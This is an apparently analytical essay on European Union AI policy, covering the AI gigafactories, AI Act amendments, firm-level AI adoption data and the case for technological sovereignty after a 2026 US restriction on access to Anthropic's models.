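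The EU has made more progress on hardware than on Draghi's other AI proposals. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) puts investment in the 19 AI factories at €2.6 billion and lists 13 smaller "antennas" attached to them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers. One of these, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Gigafactories may combine sites in several countries, which resembles the federated network Draghi wanted.

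Draghi's other ideas have changed more. The Commission has adopted the name and much of the purpose of his Cloud and AI Development Act. Its Apply AI Strategy promotes AI adoption in important industries, but this falls short of the data pools and industry models he proposed. The gigafactory contracts omit his "computing capital" scheme. They give public authorities computing time to allocate or resell, but no stake in the companies that use it.

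### Who would use the machines

In March 2025, a month after the InvestAI announcement, Martens objected that Europe would not know what to do with a model once it had trained one. He was applying his earlier argument about complementary markets to much larger machines.

The European Commission sees the shortage of computing as the main obstacle. In its view, European developers cannot train, adapt or run the next generation of models without large machines, and industry and research lose the benefits. The Commission also expects large, predictable orders to encourage European chip design. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called access to this much computing "a strategic necessity for Europe" in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026). This argument does not cover where developers would find paying customers, so it only partly answers Martens.

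The terms of the call address Martens's concerns better. He had complained that EuroHPC's rules gave start-ups no guarantees after training, but gigafactories must be able to run models as well as train them. The ready-made services are also close to what he recommends, since they bring AI to organisations that will never build a model. He also worried about unfair competition with private cloud companies, which is still possible because authorities could resell their computing time cheaply.

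Public authorities will buy only part of each site's capacity, and the consortia must sell the rest. Bidders must show evidence of customer interest, such as letters of intent, but Open Future points out that those customers can be American hyperscalers. In its impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. These companies offer operators large, long contracts and a quick return. Open Future concludes that the gigafactories may need the companies whose dominance they are supposed to reduce, and that the EU is committing to very large sites before European demand for them exists.

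The risk of idle machines falls mostly on private investors. Public payments begin only after a site has passed a technical audit and opened, so a project that fails before then costs taxpayers little. The public could still end up with computing time that nobody in Europe wants. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for machines at short notice suggests that a finished site could find tenants, though not necessarily European ones.

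Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* (2025), a study of demand for AI gigafactories, recommends that they compete with hyperscalers through their services and links to local companies. That takes commercial experience, but EuroHPC JU planned to require very little of it. At its June 2026 information session, it proposed a minimum of €5 million in revenue over three years from selling AI computing to a range of users, although each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

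### Too small, or the wrong bottleneck

The plan can also be criticized as too small. If built to the minimum size, all seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents when complete, probably around 2029. Zuckerberg expected Meta to own that many by the end of 2024. The EU would contribute at most €5 billion over several years, about what Anthropic spent in one quarter on computing it rented at short notice. Bidders can build more than the minimum, as AION intends to, but they get no extra EU money once they reach the limit for their type of site.

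Faster permits and grid connections might do more than subsidies to help Europe compete at the frontier. The price of electricity has a fairly small effect on the cost of training a model. In the cost breakdown that Martens uses, electricity accounts for 4% to 6% of that cost in the US. European prices are several times higher, but tripling the electricity bill would raise the total by only about 10%.

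Getting enough power to a site can be harder than paying for it. Bidders must have the supply for their opening phase ready within 18 months of signing, and the consortium pays for the building, site preparation and general utilities. The gigafactory money therefore does little to speed up construction. The Cloud and AI Development Act could matter more, since it aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That would add many gigawatts, while the seven gigafactories together would use less than one.

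## Regulation, adoption and dependence on foreign models

Mario Mariniello doubts that Europe needs its own frontier models. In *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths*, a short Bruegel commentary from February 2026, he writes that the EU is trying to rival the United States because it fears depending on others for AI. He considers this rivalry risky because it tempts the EU to relax its limits on training AI with sensitive data and to favour European suppliers. He also finds it incoherent, because the EU would be dropping its principles to imitate a competitor.

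Mariniello argues that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys. A European company can also build a model with biases that conflict with European values. He mentions Capgemini, a French IT company that took a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Companies follow rules when breaking them costs too much, so he wants EU law enforced more strictly and applied evenly, possibly by a body independent of the Commission. He opposes "buy European" requirements in public procurement and looser merger control for European champions.

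He also thinks a lead at the frontier is temporary. Computing keeps getting more efficient, and developers can't stop rivals from learning from their models, as DeepSeek reportedly did with OpenAI's. Europe would gain more by fitting AI into its factories and tailoring small models to individual businesses. He writes that American companies lead in development, but the US has not yet worked out how to turn AI adoption into productivity. He wants incentives to use AI to complement workers rather than replace them, so that people accept it.

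Mariniello still sees a role for the state. He favours open-source AI and would limit public computing to "what is necessary to ensure the viability of the European economy" in a disruption. He cites the precedent of electricity and telecoms, where regulated access to essential inputs let other industries grow. He doesn't explain how regulated access would work for AI. A regulator might, for example, require the owner of a dominant model to serve a small software company on the same terms as its own products.

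### Regulation as a shield or a cost

Martens also puts adoption first, but his 2024 policy brief for Bruegel treats EU privacy, copyright and AI rules as burdens to reduce. He wants the AI Office to have a "razor-sharp focus" on innovation and warns that strict enforcement would obstruct European AI companies. Mariniello, by contrast, wants the EU to "enforce more and better" as a defence against trade pressure and populism.

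They are partly thinking of different companies. Mariniello writes mainly about developers, and most of the leading ones are foreign. But the AI Act also places duties on companies that use AI systems, and in Europe those are mostly European. A German bank that screens loan applicants with an American model must also comply. Strict enforcement could therefore discourage the adoption Mariniello wants. He could reply that people accept AI more readily when the law protects them, but he offers no evidence that tougher enforcement raises adoption.

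Most of Martens's evidence concerns an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the EU since 2018. The Commission and Draghi say that EU rules attract investment by giving users confidence. Martens cites four studies against this and concludes that the GDPR reduced investment in consumer-oriented online services.

Only one of the four, by Jian Jia and colleagues, is directly about investment. They found that venture capital deals in EU technology firms fell relative to those in the US after the GDPR took effect. The others are about how much data firms stored and processed, website traffic and revenue, and websites' use of outside technology providers. Martens accepts that some consumers may be better off without the services that disappeared.

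These studies show that an EU digital law can be costly for business, but we can't infer from them how costly the AI Act will be. The GDPR affected companies that depend on personal data, such as online advertisers. A model that predicts when a machine will fail needs little personal data, and the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Most of those duties did not yet apply when Martens wrote, so nobody could have measured their effect.

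His other evidence is AI services that companies kept out of Europe. In June 2024, Meta held back its AI roll-out at the request of the Irish data protection authority. Regulators doubted that the GDPR's "legitimate interest" clause allowed Meta to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. This was again a privacy dispute, and Meta released its AI assistant in the EU about nine months later, in March 2025. OpenAI's decision to withhold a voice feature that infers emotion is more closely related to the AI Act, which bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Both cases show that regulation can delay products, but they don't show how much the delays reduced productivity.

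On copyright, Martens cites a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues to say that available training data fell by 20% to 30% after rights holders began opting out. That range fits the most important web sources in the study, but the loss across the whole dataset was nearer 5%. EU law explains only part of the loss, since websites outside Europe also block AI companies.

The EU has since moved closer to Martens's position on timing. Its first substantive amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope reports that rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and that high-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

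Other changes are closer to what Mariniello wants. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role and companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the stronger enforcement still lacks the independence Mariniello proposed. Martens had asked the EU to shorten the period of uncertainty, but the delay lengthens it for companies still waiting to learn what compliance involves.

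### How much European firms use AI

Use of AI is rising quickly from a low base. Cyprus Mail (2025), citing the EU statistics office Eurostat, reports that 19.95% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. If the share kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, it would reach about 52% in 2030, well short of the EU's 75% target. Growth has sped up, though, from about two points a year between 2021 and 2024. Adoption also varies widely by country. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%.

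AI adoption varies with firm size nearly as much as with location. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* cites Eurostat figures that 41% of large firms used AI in 2024, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small ones. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found a similar pattern in 2025, at 57.7%, 28.6% and 17.2% respectively. Ireland's overall rate was 20.2%, almost exactly the EU average. Europe has many small firms, so a strategy based on adoption has to reach companies that may have no data specialist.

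In *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), economists at the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, report that 46% of EU firms used big data analytics and AI in 2025, against 40% of American firms. On this measure, Europe compares better with the US than the usual accounts of a European lag suggest. The EU figure is much higher than Eurostat's because it includes big data analytics and because the EIB's survey gives more weight to firms that produce more.

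They also estimate the effect on total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They compare each firm before and after it adopts the technology, so lasting differences between firms don't distort the result. They find that average productivity growth between 2019 and 2025 was 0.34 percentage points higher than it would have been without adoption, and that adoption accounts for about 12% of the total gains.

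The size of this effect depends on whether the 0.34 points are a yearly figure. If they make up 12% of total growth, the total is about 2.8%, which would be very fast for one year in Europe but unremarkable over six. If the estimate covers all six years, AI and big data together added only about 0.06 points a year.

There are other reasons for caution. A firm may adopt AI in the same year that it hires a better manager or wins a large order, and the method can't separate their effects. Revoltella and colleagues also measure output by turnover, so a firm that raises its prices may look more productive. Most of the period studied came before today's models, which can do much more.

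Larger firms received most of the benefit, and the gains were greater in high-tech manufacturing. This supports the view Martens and Mariniello share, that Europe's industrial base lets it profit from AI without leading in research. But manufacturers have barely started on the uses these two have in mind. According to Inzonex, the most common uses among manufacturers that have adopted AI are marketing and sales (30.4%) and administration (27.1%). The EIB economists don't see adoption as a substitute for infrastructure, and they recommend that EU countries invest together in frontier computing to share its fixed costs.

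### The case for technological sovereignty

The more European companies rely on AI, the more they lose if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Martens raised this problem in 2024. He argued that splitting the EU and US markets would hurt both, because developers need a global market to recover the cost of frontier models. If Europe wanted its own models anyway, taxpayers would have to cover most of the cost, a subsidy he called "the price for geopolitical independence". He expected dependence to be limited because many models are at least partly open.

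His argument assumes that Europeans can keep buying access, but in 2026 they briefly could not. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the US government relaxed the controls.

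The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, used this episode to make the strongest argument for European models. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls relying on applications alone risky, because an application built on a foreign model fails when the model does. Keeping the data centre in France doesn't help if the model's owner can still switch the model off. The council wants part of Europe's public computing reserved for frontier research, and wants public buyers and large companies to create demand for European suppliers.

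This is a serious problem for Mariniello's claim that rules matter more than nationality. The EU can fine an American company for how it treats European users, but it can't make the company defy the US government. His claim holds for bias and privacy, where the danger is how a company behaves in Europe, but not for access, which depends on American rules.

Mariniello's proposed reserve of public computing and his support for open source partly address this problem. Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, nobody can switch it off remotely. If Europe had enough machines to run such models, essential services could continue through a cut-off. He doesn't say how large the reserve should be. It would have to grow as more companies came to depend on AI, so the "necessary" minimum could become very large if his adoption strategy succeeded.

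Nick Reiners thinks Europe has overreacted. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), he explains the June order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safety limits). Export controls were the only tool the administration had. He argues that it has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. But he reports that the EU asked Washington to guarantee future access to chips and models and received no guarantee, even an informal one.

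A European frontier programme can be treated as insurance against losing access to US models. Suppose it cost €10 billion a year and prevented a loss of 1% of EU GDP, about €180 billion, each time the US cut off access. It would pay for itself if cut-offs came more often than once every 18 years. If open-weight models could already prevent three quarters of that loss, the programme would save only €45 billion each time, and cut-offs would have to come more often than once every four and a half years. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for a European frontier model depends on the quality of open alternatives.

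European businesses have reacted less strongly than governments. Raconteur describes companies resisting pressure to buy local because they fear it would make them less efficient. Some banks outside the US are spreading their business across several AI suppliers, according to Risk.net's *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. This protects a bank from an order against one company, but not from one covering every American developer unless some of its suppliers are from elsewhere.

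### The 2026 tech sovereignty package

The Commission presented its own response, a tech sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen says Europe can't risk depending on others for the technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids running. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) estimates that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

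The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with strategies for open source and for AI in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. These are mostly sums the Commission hopes to mobilise from public and private sources. Open source, which Mariniello favours, would get €2 billion over seven years.

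Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, member states would assess sovereignty risks and public bodies would follow a common procurement framework, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The aim is to protect them from a "kill switch" and foreign snooping. The Centre for European Reform's commentary *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) notes that the Commission denies wanting to exclude foreign firms.

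Several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposed Act discriminatory, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. But Open Future argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence as a matter of information security. If Open Future is right, Mariniello has less reason to fear protectionism, but the public sector will remain about as dependent as it is now. The Act was still a proposal in mid-November, so it had not yet affected purchasing.

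### Whether the frontier converges

Mariniello's case is strongest if followers catch up quickly. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. This slightly overstates their performance, since the best of them are still some months behind the leading public American models, and American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. But a lag of months is short enough to support Mariniello's view that no lead lasts long.

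However, catching up is easier than leading. A year before Mariniello's article, Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) made this point about DeepSeek, which had mainly optimised existing models. Followers can only learn from the leaders' models if they have access to them. The French council reports that Fable 5 automatically limited its output when it detected attempts to train a student model on its answers. If such defences work, the copying that Mariniello's forecast depends on will become slower and more expensive.

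On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If other laboratories did the same, open-weight developers would have time to catch up with the models the public can use. But the gap between those models and the laboratories' internal ones could widen, because rivals can't query the internal models to learn from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development but rejects stopping or pausing it.

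A few months' delay in getting a new model hardly matters to most companies. A carmaker that takes two years to reorganise a plant can use a model that is a few months old. But delay matters in cybersecurity, because attackers may have the newest tools while defenders wait. In April, Anthropic limited its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, to a group of mainly American companies and government agencies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that European banks and governments therefore couldn't test their defences against it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had got access. Early access for a few European institutions would address this delay more directly than a European frontier model, but only Anthropic and the US government can grant it.

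Relying on Chinese open-weight models has its own risks. The Bruegel commentary on DeepSeek notes that Chinese developers must follow national security rules and keep their models from criticising the Chinese political system. Italy blocked DeepSeek's service in January 2025 over data transfers to China. A company that runs the model on its own machines can keep its data in-house, but any censorship learned in training remains. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models. A European developer such as Mistral could supply an open alternative. Its models would only need to be close enough to the frontier for companies to switch to them if they lost access to better ones.
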